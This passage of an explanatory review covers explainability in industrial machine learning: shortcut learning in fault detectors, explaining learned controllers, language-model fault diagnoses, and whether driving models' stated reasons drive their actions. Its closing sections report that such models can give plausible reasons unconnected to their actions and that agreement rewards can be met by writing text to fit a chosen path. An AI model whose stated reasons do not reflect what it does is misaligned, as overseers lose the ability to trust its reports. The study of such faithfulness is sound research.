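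The recording equipment can cause the same problem. If every recording of a damaged bearing contains electrical interference that the healthy recordings lack, the model can detect the interference instead of the damage, and separating the bearings will not help. Attribution by frequency might expose this because the interference would stand out at a frequency unrelated to the bearing.

Models that learn without fault labels can also rely on the wrong features. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, found that many anomaly detectors gave correct answers this way. Often the detector's structure prevented it from using the relevant features, so more data would not fix the problem.

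### A procedure for the engineer

These cases suggest the following procedure:

1. Collect explanations for many cases, including correct predictions. A shortcut often produces correct predictions, so a review limited to errors can miss it. Group the cases by machine, speed, load and recording date.
2. Compare the explanations with known physics. For a cracked outer ring, check whether the important frequency changes in proportion to the bearing's speed.
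3. Form a hypothesis that predicts specific errors. If the press model relies on speed, it should misclassify slow defective strokes and fast normal ones.
4. Change one thing. Try better data first, then the input window or the model, and use a penalty on explanations if suitable data are unavailable.
5. Measure again on machines or production runs that played no part in the earlier steps. Compare the result with ordinary tuning to find out whether the explanations added anything.

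Decker and colleagues quantified the comparison with physics for three networks trained on artificially damaged bearings. They calculated the share of each network's attribution that fell on the fault frequency and its multiples. All three networks found at least 99% of the faults in the training data, so those results gave little reason to prefer one. When tested on bearings with genuine damage, the network with the highest share found 96% of the faults, the next found 81%, and the last found 64%.

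The measure ranked the networks correctly, but it was tested on only three networks and five genuinely damaged bearings. It also did not show that the best network was good enough. That network found only 58% of the faults when the speed dropped from 1,500 to 900 turns a minute. A low share is not always a bad sign, because some real faults produce no clear peak at the expected frequency, and a network may detect them in another way.

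### Whether explanations help developers more than operators

A developer has time to test an explanation before acting on it. If Jutte and Odyurt had been wrong about the longer window, they would have wasted a training run. An operator who follows a wrong explanation, however, may shut down a healthy machine or leave a failing one running. Most attribution methods also describe the model, which is what developers want to know about.

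The evidence supports only the narrower claim that developers can use explanations to find some faults in a model. None of these studies compared developers with and without explanations, or compared developers with operators. Menadjiev and colleagues have not yet tested whether experts find their explanations useful. Vieira and colleagues exposed the bearing shortcut by changing how they divided the data, without using explanations. The time available may also matter more than the person's job. A maintenance engineer with 30 days' warning can check an explanation much as a developer would, by inspecting the pump before replacing it.

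A mistake that leads a developer to approve a bad model can do more harm than one that wastes an experiment. After the final correction to the press model, its explanations no longer pointed to the four marked parts of the stroke, but its accuracy was still only 0.82. A developer who checked only the explanations might have released the model to a factory, where it would have passed defective parts or rejected good ones.

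## Explaining a learned controller

A learned controller acts on its own, whereas a model that predicts wear leaves a person to decide what to do next. The operator may notice the controller's action only when a valve opens at an unexpected time, and must then decide whether to take over. Knowing what the action is meant to achieve helps the operator make that decision.

### State, action, reward and value

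Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the controller reads the state (the measurements that describe the process) and outputs an action. The simulator returns a reward, a number that engineers define to measure how well the process is running. Training adjusts the controller's policy, usually a neural network, until its actions produce a high total reward.

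Suppose a learned controller replaces the tank's fixed rule. A pump now supplies the water, and the price of its electricity triples at certain hours. Once a minute, the controller reads the level L and the time until the price rises, then opens or shuts valve V. The reward is −1 for each minute of pumping at the low price, −3 for each minute at the high price, and a further −1 for each minute with the level above 1.5 metres. It subtracts 100 points if the tank overflows or the level falls far below 0.8 metres.

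Shutting V always looks best for the next minute because it costs nothing, but a tank that never fills will run low. The controller therefore needs the value of an action, which includes its later effects:

Q(state, action) = reward now + expected total of later rewards if the policy chooses every later action

### What an attribution leaves out

Five minutes before the price rises, the level is 1.2 metres and V stays open. The old rule would have shut it, so the operator wonders what is wrong. An attribution might show that the time until the price rise counted towards opening V and that the level counted against it. That may be faithful, but it omits the purpose, which is to fill the tank to 1.6 metres while electricity is cheap so that V can stay shut for the first seven and a half minutes of the expensive period.

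Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif (2026), in *Hierarchical Causal Abduction*, describe the same difficulty in a greenhouse with an upper limit of 25 °C. The controller starts cooling at 22 °C because it predicts that the temperature will otherwise reach 28 °C a few steps later. The current temperature does not explain the cooling. An attribution that includes the weather forecast could point to the sunshine, but not to the 25 °C limit if that limit is a fixed part of the control problem rather than an input.

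Attributions can still help during development. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, a 2025 study of industrial compressed air, combines gradients and SHAP with the simpler technique of feeding the policy hand-picked states and observing its response, for example the point at which it switches a compressor on. This lets an engineer check whether the control logic is plausible before installing it.

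### Copying the policy into a decision tree

An engineer who wants to see the whole policy can train a simple model to imitate it, which researchers call distillation. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, an algorithm that distils a policy into a decision tree:

1. Run the network in the simulator and record the states it visits.
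2. Query the network for its action in each recorded state.
3. Weight each state by Q for the network's action minus the lowest Q for any action. This is the cost of the worst possible mistake in that state.
4. Draw a training set in which states with high weights appear more often, and fit a tree to it.
5. Let the tree control the simulated process, add the states it visits to the collection, and go back to step 2. After a set number of rounds, keep the tree that does best in validation.

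The tree has to generate some of its own training states because its mistakes lead to states the network never reaches. A tree trained only on the network's runs has no examples of how to recover from them. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) instead adds noise that pushes the original controller close to failure and records how it recovers.

The weights matter because a tree of limited size cannot copy every decision the controller makes. In the tank, a wrong move at 1 metre might lose half a point, while opening V at 1.95 metres causes an overflow and loses 100. The state at 1.95 metres then gets 200 times the weight of the state at 1 metre. On a version of the video game Pong, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to play perfectly, while the same procedure without weights needed 7,967.

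Even with weights, a tree can be too large to read. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, Bastani and colleagues' tree earned 96% of the network's reward but had 9,757 nodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) limited its trees to a size of 1,024 and lost 44% on the same kind of task. The original controllers differed, so tree size may not explain the whole gap. On the much easier task of balancing a pole on a cart, the loss was about 2%.

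Better inputs can also make a tree smaller. The tree in the physics-aware study used a combined measure of the current error and how fast it is changing, as conventional controllers do. One test of this measure can replace many tests of its two parts, and the tree needed a depth of only seven. But anyone reading the tree has to understand the combined measure.

### Why agreement is a poor test

Suppose a tree agrees with the network in 98% of states. If its errors are independent, the chance that it agrees through 200 steps is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. For a tank controlled once a minute, 200 steps take 3 hours and 20 minutes. After the first disagreement, the tree may also bring the system to a state that the network never reached and the training data didn't cover, where the 98% no longer applies.

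In practice, errors are unlikely to be independent, and many are harmless. Opening V a minute late at 1 metre hardly matters, but one wrong action at 1.95 metres floods the floor. Bastani and colleagues construct an extreme case with two simple policies. One matches the best policy in all but one state yet gets no reward, because the reward depends entirely on that state. The other differs from the best policy in almost every state and gets nearly the maximum reward.

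The agreement rate therefore cannot replace a closed-loop test, in which the tree chooses every action and must then act in the states that result. Step 3 uses costs because, as Bastani and colleagues prove, the total reward the tree loses equals the sum of the costs of its actions in the states that the tree itself visits.

### Results from a power grid, a wind farm and a heat pump

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) distilled a neural network into a decision tree with 199 nodes. The network relieves overloaded lines in a simulated grid with 14 substations by switching connections. The tree chose the same action as the network in only 78.3% of the test states, but it performed better. In 100 test episodes of up to three weeks, the tree kept the grid running to the end in 59 and the network did so in 37.

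Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the network was only partly trained and sometimes chose a poor action at random, while the tree always takes the same action in the same state. The task may also have a simple solution. One leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same switching action. A collection of 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total survived almost exactly as long as the single tree. The study did not test a controller that always chooses this action, so we can't tell how much the rest of the tree contributes.

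The tree was also a poor explanation of the network. The researchers found that the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how they were connected. An operator who used the tree to explain the network's actions could have been misled, even though the tree was the better controller.

Bruninx, Verstraeten and colleagues (2026), in *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control*, used something other than a tree for Norther, a 370-megawatt Belgian offshore wind farm. A wind farm that deviates from its schedule earns or loses money depending on whether the deviation helps balance the grid. Their readable model adds up separate terms:

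change in output = constant + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Each *f*ᵢ is a curve that an engineer can plot, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map for a pair of inputs. The terms add up exactly to the action, so no one has to estimate an attribution. Bruninx and colleagues simulated six months with real data and compared the cost of imbalances with the cost of using no control:

| Controller | Cost reduction |
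|---|---|
| Fixed price threshold, common in industry | 54% |
| Tree of depth 2 | 62% |
| Tree of depth 3 | 77% |
| Seven terms, chosen with expert knowledge | 82% |
| Fifteen terms | 89% |
| Neural network | 93% |

Part of the drop from 89% to 82% came from removing behaviour that an expert could not justify. One term made the farm continue in the direction of its own forecast error, whether or not that helped the grid. A person could find this only because the term was visible. Seeing the model's behaviour did not always fully explain it, however. The model cuts output unusually sharply when the price is between −150 and −200 euros per megawatt-hour. The researchers found that such prices were more likely to stay negative, but could only guess that other companies' trading rules were the reason.

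In *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees*, Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025) distilled a neural network that controls a heat pump into trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes. Ordinary differentiable decision trees have the same depth on every branch. The paper's method instead adds each new node where the tree differs most from the network, so easy decisions take fewer steps. With enough nodes, these trees came closer to the network's reward than full trees of the same size. The results come from 14 simulated days and are shown as box plots, so it is hard to say how much performance the smallest trees lose.

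### If the tree works as well, why keep the network?

If a decision tree performs as well as the network, there is a good case for controlling the plant with the tree. The path that produced an action is then its explanation, so the explanation is faithful by construction. The network can still be used offline to generate training data.

A company may prefer the network because it performs better than the tree, which in the wind farm is worth a significant amount of money. But the network can only perform better by sometimes acting differently, and in those states the tree explains an action that the network did not take. The tree is therefore least useful as an explanation in the situations that justify keeping the network. It can still give a developer an overview of the policy, provided that the developer also sees where the two disagree.

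Equal average performance does not quite justify the switch, though. In one episode, the grid tree briefly loaded a line to more than 120% of its limit, although it completed all three weeks. Dmitruka and Freivalds call the tree a candidate for use and recommend independent safeguards, such as blocking dangerous actions and returning to cautious operation in unfamiliar states. None of the controllers in this comparison has run a real grid, wind farm or building.

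### Training a readable controller directly

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that distillation produces a poor controller when a tree cannot approximate the network well. A different tree might have performed well with another strategy. Some researchers therefore search for a good readable controller from the start. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) optimises the tree itself and shows that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best possible balance of size and performance.

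The controller can also be a formula. *Kozax* (2025) describes software for genetic programming, which keeps a population of formulas, tests each one on the control task, and combines and alters the best. The software found formulas that swing a two-part pendulum upright, and it did not need a network to imitate.

A third form is a short program. For the tank, it might be:

- If L is at least 1.6 metres, shut V.
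- Otherwise, if the price rises within five minutes, open V.
- Otherwise, shut V when L reaches 1.2 metres and open it when L falls to 0.8.

An operator can predict what this program will do, which is a stricter test of readability than following it afterwards. But someone had to choose the kinds of conditions it may contain. *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis* (2025) notes that such restrictions limit what a program can express. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which learns programs for scheduling work, found that longer programs can perform better but are harder to understand, and limited program depth to four.

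Many plants already have a readable procedure, so learning can be limited to tuning its numbers. In the tank's program, these would be the three levels and the five minutes. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) does this for chemical processes, where staff often follow written recipes supported by simple controllers. It reports that tuning the recipe takes much less data than learning a whole policy. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu and Hernandez (2026) similarly used a learned agent to find good settings for a conventional controller, which still controls the process, on a simulated industrial benchmark.

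This seems the easiest option for control-room operators to accept, because they keep a procedure they know. They can see from the program that V opens five minutes before the price rises, but not why five is better than three.

### Explaining an action by its consequences

Explaining why a controller chose one action over another requires comparing what would happen in each case. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning in terms of Expected Consequences* (2018) proposed comparing the expected results of the chosen action with those of an action the user had thought it would take.

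In the tank, the operator expected V to shut at 1.2 metres. The software can simulate both courses until the level is back at about 0.8 metres, roughly twelve minutes later. If V stays open, the pump runs for five minutes at the low price. If V shuts now, the tank drains to 0.8 metres in four minutes, and the pump has to run for one minute at the low price and three at the high price. The rounded rewards are:

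| Course | Pumping cost | Time above 1.5 m | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep V open until the price rises | −5 | −2 | −7 |
| Shut V now, as the old rule would | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Advantage of keeping V open | +5 | −2 | +3 |

The message could be "Filling early to avoid the high price. Level will peak at 1.6 metres." This gives the operator a reason and a prediction to check. If the level keeps rising after the price changes, something is wrong.

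The operator asked about the old rule, so the simulation has to follow that rule for long enough to show its effect. If it shut V for only one minute and then let the learned controller continue, V would reopen at once and the difference would be much smaller.

The columns of the table illustrate reward decomposition. Engineers divide the reward into named parts, and the controller learns a separate value for each part *c*:

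Q(state, action) = Σ Q*c*(state, action)

The controller still chooses the action with the highest total. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) explains that a single total mixes an action's advantages and disadvantages, which hides the trade-off. With separate values, the display can leave out minor parts and show just enough advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. In the tank example, the advantage in pumping cost alone outweighs them.

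This method only works if the engineers divide the reward into parts before training. If a plant buys a finished controller from a vendor and has a good simulator, its engineers could simulate both courses of action and add up each part of the reward themselves.

Both versions depend on predicting how the plant will behave. If the learned values underestimate the risk of an overflow, the explanation will repeat the error. A simulation can also start from the wrong state. If L is stuck at 0.9 metres when the real level is 1.7, the simulation would predict a level of 1.4 metres after five more minutes of filling, but the tank would overflow.

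There is little evidence from industrial use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that researchers have applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments, such as grid worlds and Atari games. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) went a little further by testing their method on diabetes control and a lunar landing game. The method looks for a sequence of actions that would have given a better result with the smallest change to the original sequence.

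Comparisons are not always easier to understand than complete descriptions. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gave people either a complete description of a policy or its differences from a policy they could look up. The complete description generally worked better when it was no longer than the comparison, and it was no worse when it was longer. The study covered whole policies and did not directly test messages about a single valve, but it is a reason to compare the learned controller with a rule that operators already know by heart.

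### Controllers that can report which limit mattered

Model predictive control predicts the consequences of actions without a learned policy. At each step, an optimiser uses a model of the plant to compare many possible action sequences and chooses the one that best meets the objective while keeping the plant within its limits. The controller carries out the first action, then repeats the process with new measurements. The plant model may come from data, but the objective and the limits are written down.

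The optimiser can report which limits are active, meaning that the best plan reaches them. It can also report a shadow price for each limit, which is how much the cost would fall if that limit were relaxed by one unit. If allowing 26 °C in the greenhouse would save two euros of cooling, the 25 °C limit has a shadow price of two euros per degree. A limit that the plan never reaches has a shadow price of zero.

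Naagarajan and colleagues combine these figures with a map of physical causes and patterns in past data. They then solve the problem again without the cooling. If the predicted temperature exceeds the limit, the cooling was necessary. A language model puts the result into words.

The method scored 0.478 and LIME scored 0.311 on a measure that compares explanations with reasons written by people. Experts gave the method lukewarm ratings of 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.21 for trust. The study calls all three kinds of evidence essential, but in its chemical plant, removing the patterns from past data slightly raised the score, from 0.406 to 0.415. The checks on limits and repeated solutions need access to the optimisation problem, so the method does not yet work for a black-box learned policy.

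Even with this access, a controller's behavior can be difficult to explain. *Explainable LP-MPC* (Siang and O'Connor, 2025) describes refinery controllers with tens to hundreds of variables, where a small disturbance can change which limits are active and therefore the whole strategy. Staff search through large tables to find out why the controller is cutting the feed rate. If they find no satisfactory answer, operators may switch the controller off.

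Siang and O'Connor divide each shadow price among the variables that the controller can still move. In their small example, a shadow price of about −56 consists of −81 from one variable and +25 from another. An assignment algorithm then pairs each active limit with the variable mainly responsible for holding it. An engineer can compare these pairs with the controller's original design to see where the controller is behaving differently. Siang and O'Connor do not report whether operators leave the controller on more often as a result.

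### What a proof adds

An explanation of one action does not show that the controller will act safely later. Formal verification instead tries to prove a statement about every state in a given range, for example that a tank never overflows.

The three-line program for the tank is simple enough to verify by hand. When the level is below 1.6 metres, V may be open for the next minute, but even from just below 1.6 metres the level stays under 1.68. At 1.6 metres or above, the program shuts V and the level falls. A tank that starts below 1.68 metres therefore never rises above it, however the price changes and however long the program runs.

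Verification software does something similar with larger controllers. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) starts from boxes that contain all possible initial states and calculates boxes that contain every state the plant could reach next. If none of these boxes touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe in the model. The boxes may also include states the plant cannot reach, so a failed proof does not always mean a real fault. The calculation is much easier for controllers that give one fixed action for each region of states, as most decision trees do.

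A neural network is harder to verify because its output can change throughout a region. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) points out that a direct proof over many steps must include a copy of the network for each step. *BehaVerify* (2026) notes that checking the network alone cannot capture how it behaves in the control loop.

Verification can find faults that tests miss. Bastani and colleagues distilled a controller for a simple version of Pong into a tree with 31 nodes, which played perfectly in tests. The verification software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. After adding one node to correct this, they proved in under five seconds that the new tree never loses. The original network did not have this fault, but nobody could establish whether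 it had others. A proof about a tree covers only that tree, which is another reason to run the plant with the verified controller.

*Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024) verifies decision trees that set the temperature in a simulated building. One rule was that whenever the room is too cold, the controller must set a target above the current temperature. In the tree for Tucson, 88 of the 1,646 leaves broke this rule. The software found these leaves by computing which states lead to each leaf, and then corrected them. Someone reading explanations of individual decisions would have found the fault only if one of those decisions came from a faulty leaf.

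This guarantees that the controller pushes the temperature in the right direction, but not that the room becomes comfortable. For rooms that are already comfortable, An and colleagues could only estimate a probability of about 95% that the next step is safe. They argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking many, which would be true of a proof with no exceptions, but here the risk of failure grows with each step. If failures were independent, a 95% chance of staying comfortable at each 15-minute step would leave only about a 36% chance of staying comfortable for five hours.

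A proof also depends on its model of the plant. The tank proof assumes that L is correct, that V responds to commands, and that no more than 20 litres a minute flow in. If L sticks at 0.9 metres while V is open, the program never shuts V and the tank overflows, although the proof contains no error. An engineer can still use the result to place the float switch described earlier. A switch at 1.6 metres would trip during normal filling, but one at 1.7 metres would not. Because it does not use L, the higher switch would still shut off the water about five minutes before an overflow.

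## Explanations written by language models

A language model can put the output of almost any explanation method into sentences, as one did for the greenhouse controller. In plant monitoring, it usually describes the output of a separate detector, and an engineer can check that description against the detector and the plant. In some newer cars and robots, a single model produces both the action and the stated reason for it. That reason is harder to check, because someone has to find out whether it affected the action.

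### How a wrong ranking becomes a convincing paragraph

In the usual pipeline, a detector raises an alarm and an attribution method ranks the signals. Software then retrieves plant documents about the highest-ranked signals, and a language model writes a diagnosis from the ranking and the documents. Retrieval is meant to make the model rely on the plant's manuals instead of its general knowledge.

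Suppose the tank has such a pipeline and L is stuck at 0.9 metres. The first detector attributes three quarters of the alarm to F, so the software fetches the manual for the flow meter. According to the manual, deposits can make the meter read high, and technicians should throttle the outlet pipe before cleaning it. The language model writes: "Flow meter F is reading about 2 litres a minute too high, probably because of deposits. Throttle the outlet pipe and clean the meter."

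An operator who follows the advice will make the tank overflow sooner, even though the 2-litre gap is real and the advice comes from the manual. A bar chart of the attribution would at least have shown that L was involved, but the paragraph doesn't mention it.

Errors can enter at every step:

| Step | Possible error at the tank | What the operator reads |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The alarm sounds because a technician is testing F | A cause for a fault that does not exist |
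| Attribution | F ranks above L | A detailed account of the wrong instrument |
| Retrieval | The software finds the manual for an older valve | Directions to a manual override that is no longer there |
| Writing | The language model adds that L has been rising | A false reading among true ones |

People usually call the last error a hallucination. A better language model would hallucinate less often, but it might still faithfully summarize a wrong ranking.

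In *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems*, Dave, Nguyen and Vilim (2024) use a language model to explain the output of PRO-AID, a tool that diagnoses faults from plant data and physics-based models of the components. The explanation therefore starts from a diagnosis of the plant and avoids the ranking step, but someone has to build the physics-based models first.

### FaultExplainer

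Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *FaultExplainer*, built a pipeline for the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant. Its detector uses principal component analysis, which replaces the plant's many signals with a smaller number of combined variables. It then measures how far the plant is from normal:

T² = Σ *t*ᵢ² / λᵢ

Here *t*ᵢ is the current value of combined variable *i*, and λᵢ is its variance in normal operation. An alarm sounds when six consecutive values of T² exceed a threshold. The software divides T² among the original signals and sends the language model the six largest contributors, their changes from normal, and a description of the process. The model must then suggest three causes.

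Khan and colleagues tested two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview, on 15 faults. The detector missed 4 of them, leaving 11 to explain. When the prompt listed all 15 possible causes, GPT-4o included the right one among its three guesses for 7 faults, and o1-preview did so for 9. Their first guesses were right for 4 and 5 faults, respectively.

The scoring was also lenient. Khan and colleagues treated some causes, such as a sudden change and a random variation in the same feed, as interchangeable because the six signals were not enough to distinguish them. Under these rules, giving the same three well-chosen causes for every fault, without looking at any data, would also have scored 7 out of 11. GPT-4o's answers varied little, since it suggested the loss of feed A for all 11 faults.

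Without the list of causes, each model suggested a correct or related cause for 8 of the 11 faults. Khan and colleagues themselves judged which causes were related and which passages were invented, so the study doesn't show whether operators would find the texts useful or notice the errors.

The best explanations separated the fault from the plant's response to it, which a ranking cannot do. This is often the hard part of reading an alarm. When pressure fell in a supply pipe, for example, the flow dropped by 8.9% while the controller's command to the feed valve rose by 13.1%. Both models' explanations attributed this rise to the controller compensating for the lost pressure.

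The models' explanations could be just as fluent when they were wrong. In one test, the temperature of feed C varied at random, but none of the six selected signals measured it directly. o1-preview attributed the fault to a slow decline in the chemical reaction and explained how this would produce the changes in all six signals. GPT-4o attributed it to a loss of feed A, although feed A had risen by 44%, and suggested that the controller was compensating for a "perceived loss".

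o1-preview also accounted for all six changes when it correctly diagnosed the pressure loss. An operator therefore cannot take a complete story as a sign that the diagnosis is right.

### Adding a language model to a better diagnostic tool

Language models have improved since then, but a newer study found that they can still make a good diagnostic tool less accurate. In *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools*, Kim (2026) gave seven recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, numerical summaries of 150 runs of the same simulated plant. The models had to choose among six conditions, first alone and then with a diagnosis from a specialist model, a simple statistical classifier trained on the plant's data.

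| Source of the final diagnosis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Language models alone | 64.7% |
| Language models with the specialist's diagnosis | 77.4% |
| Specialist alone | 83.3% |
| Perfect choice between language model and specialist | 92.8% |

The specialist's help made the language models more accurate, but a plant would have done better to use the specialist's diagnosis directly. In 295 cases the specialist was right and the language model was initially wrong, and the model's final answer was still wrong in 140 of them. The language models abandoned correct answers less often, ending up wrong in 15 of the 99 cases where only the language model was right at first.

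Kim then instructed the models to weigh both sources and not defer automatically to either. This reduced the errors from 15 to 6 but increased the missed corrections from 140 to 161. Warning a language model against relying too readily on other tools can therefore make it ignore good advice.

In another test, on bearing vibrations, most models were less likely to abandon a correct diagnosis after wrong advice when the summary included the expected fault frequencies and what each one meant. Grouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem brought no such benefit, so the improvement probably came from the added physical information rather than the tidier layout.

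Kim's preprint evaluates the chosen diagnosis, not the quality of the written explanation. He selected a specialist that made enough errors for the test to be informative, so the results may differ with a stronger or weaker one. But the results are a good reason to keep the specialist's unaltered diagnosis on the screen beside anything a language model writes about it.

### AXIS, a worked design

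*AXIS*, a master's dissertation (Dutta, 2025), describes such a pipeline in detail. The pipeline uses the SWaT water-treatment data, a neural-network detector, and the combined ranking that Fung and colleagues proposed. The software uses the top-ranked component to search 230 documents, including component specifications, process descriptions and 83 known attack methods. The language model, gpt-4o-mini, then writes a summary and lists possible causes, likely effects and recommended actions.

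The main tests used eight attacks for which the ranking had already identified the right component, so they can show whether retrieval improves the text, but not how often the whole pipeline is right. The full design averaged 5 out of 6 on Dutta's scoring scheme, compared with 3.5 for a version with simpler retrieval. Six people with little or no relevant experience gave its explanations a perfect average score for trustworthiness, but they had seen only cases where the ranking was correct.

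Dutta then tried an attack for which the ranking was wrong. The attacker had manipulated two chemical sensors in the fourth and fifth stages, but a conductivity sensor in the second stage ranked first. Given only that sensor's signal, the language model described a minor conductivity disturbance and missed the attack. Given the top three signals, which included those from both manipulated sensors, it correctly treated the large chemical changes as the main problem.

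This is one example, but the remedy takes little effort and makes sense for the tank too. If the language model receives the recent values of L, V and F, it has the evidence that the level is not rising although the valve is open. It cannot detect the conflict from F alone.

The writing step took about 16 seconds on average. Together with the wait for the combined ranking, this would push the explanation past the tank's 20-second limit.

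### When the model that acts also gives the reason

Some researchers also let the language model act on its diagnosis. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, used one to manage abnormal situations in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The model returns one of twelve diagnoses and an action from a restricted set each time the software calls it. It cannot move a valve directly, and a separate program tests each proposed change before the plant carries it out.

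In 15 episodes, the basic controllers alone would have let the plant shut down. The language model prevented all 15 shutdowns and gave the right diagnosis at least once in every episode. A fixed table of rules triggered by alarm thresholds also prevented all 15, but identified the right cause in only two. Preventing a shutdown therefore did not require the right diagnosis, so a good outcome alone cannot show that the stated diagnosis led to the action.

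Researchers have studied this problem most closely in driving. A vision-language-action model reads camera images, writes text about the scene, and outputs a path for the car to follow over the next few seconds. The text, such as "Nudge left due to the stopped truck", looks like an explanation of the path.

Researchers have to translate between words and coordinates to score whether a model's written explanation agrees with the car's path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes an earlier study that extracted keywords from the text and compared them with rules about the car's motion. "Slow down", for example, would match a path on which the car loses speed. Phrases such as "yield to the cyclist" are harder to score because their meaning depends on where the cyclist is.

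Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, used a simpler score. They took scenes in which the text stated a move to the left or right and checked on which side the path ended. They also changed the text and measured how far the path moved:

effect of an edit = path change after the edit − path change after a harmless paraphrase

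Subtracting the paraphrase's effect removes the effect of wording alone. The table gives each effect as a percentage of the change caused by blanking the camera images. The top two models drove through a different set of scenes from the bottom two.

| Model | Path ends on the stated side | Text deleted | Decision rewritten | Decision taken from another scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 | 19% | 8% | 1% |
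| ORION | Too few cases | 7% | −1% | 1% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 7% | 15% | 2% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0% | 19% | 14% |

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its stated direction, yet giving it a decision from another scene hardly changed the path. Deleting the text had a much larger effect, so AutoVLA seems to depend more on having some text than on what the text says. By contrast, changing the meaning of Alpamayo-1.5's text changed its path, but the path ended on the stated side less than half the time.

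The direction score is crude, since a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still ends up to the right. This could explain some of the mismatches in the Alpamayo models. The percentages can also make an effect look smaller than it is. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting the decision moved the end of the path about 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing it did, which is over half the width of a typical lane.

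*CausalDriveBench* (2026) found an even weaker connection between reasons and paths in the driving models it tested. When it inserted reasons for emergency braking, turning and hard acceleration into the same scene, the paths stayed nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion.

### Why a match does not show that the reason produced the action

The text and the path can agree because both come from the same images. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and the left turn.

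Suppose the tank's learned controller writes a reason for each action. A flaw in training makes it keep V open until the level reaches 1.6 metres, whatever the price of electricity. Five minutes before the price rises, it writes "Filling early to avoid the high price". This explanation sounds sensible and fits the action, but the price did not affect what the controller did. The operator will find this out only when the controller also fills the tank at the high price.

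Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, state the difference formally. An ordinary driving model chooses its path from

*p*(path | text, images)

so the images can affect the path without going through the text. In a fully faithful model, the images would lead to a description, the description to a justification, the justification to a decision, and the decision to the path. The last step would then be

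*p*(path | decision)

Changing the decision from "keep lane" to "turn right" would have to produce a right turn, because the images could affect the path only through that decision.

Foutter and colleagues prove that a model whose explanation describes how it computes its path would pass every consistency check, assuming the checks are accurate. A failed check is therefore evidence against an explanation. However, a model can write a consistent explanation while computing its path another way, so passing doesn't prove that the explanation is true.

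A car can ignore altered text and still drive well. If someone replaced the text with "the road is clear" while a pedestrian was crossing, the car should still brake. But if the car ignores the text, it is misleading to present the text as the reason for what the car did.

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to remove objects named in the models' reasons. The new texts no longer mentioned those objects, which suggests that the models had not simply invented them. But the path did not always match the new text. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's text changed from a nudge to the right to a nudge to the left, while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

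### Training the words and actions to agree

Developers have started to train driving models so that their stated reasoning or decisions match their actions. *Commit2Drive* (2026) describes several approaches. Alpamayo-R1's training rewards agreement between the reasoning and the action. DriveMA outputs a short driving decision before the path, and its training rewards agreement between the two.

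Such a reward makes the text a better explanation only if the model learns to use the text to choose its path. The model can earn the same reward by learning to write text that fits a path it would have chosen anyway.

According to Manalu and colleagues, the two Alpamayo models have the same structure, but only Alpamayo-1.5 received additional training by reinforcement learning. Its path responded more than Alpamayo-R1's to changes in the meaning of the text, particularly when the decision came from another scene. But the model followed its stated direction no more often than Alpamayo-R1 did.

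Foutter and colleagues used 200 scenes to compare the driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each explanation fitted the image. The later version often produced better paths even when its explanation was no better, or worse, so better driving is weak evidence of better explanations.

A second model, called Pinocchio, was trained to check whether the text fits the images and whether each step follows from the one before. Using its scores as a reward improved the paper's measure of faithfulness by 4% over the best existing consistency training and by 18% over training for path accuracy alone. In artificially edited scenes with rare events, the resulting model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading existing model. This result is more persuasive than the consistency scores because it tests how the model reacts to a changed situation,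 but it doesn't prove that the text produced the reaction.

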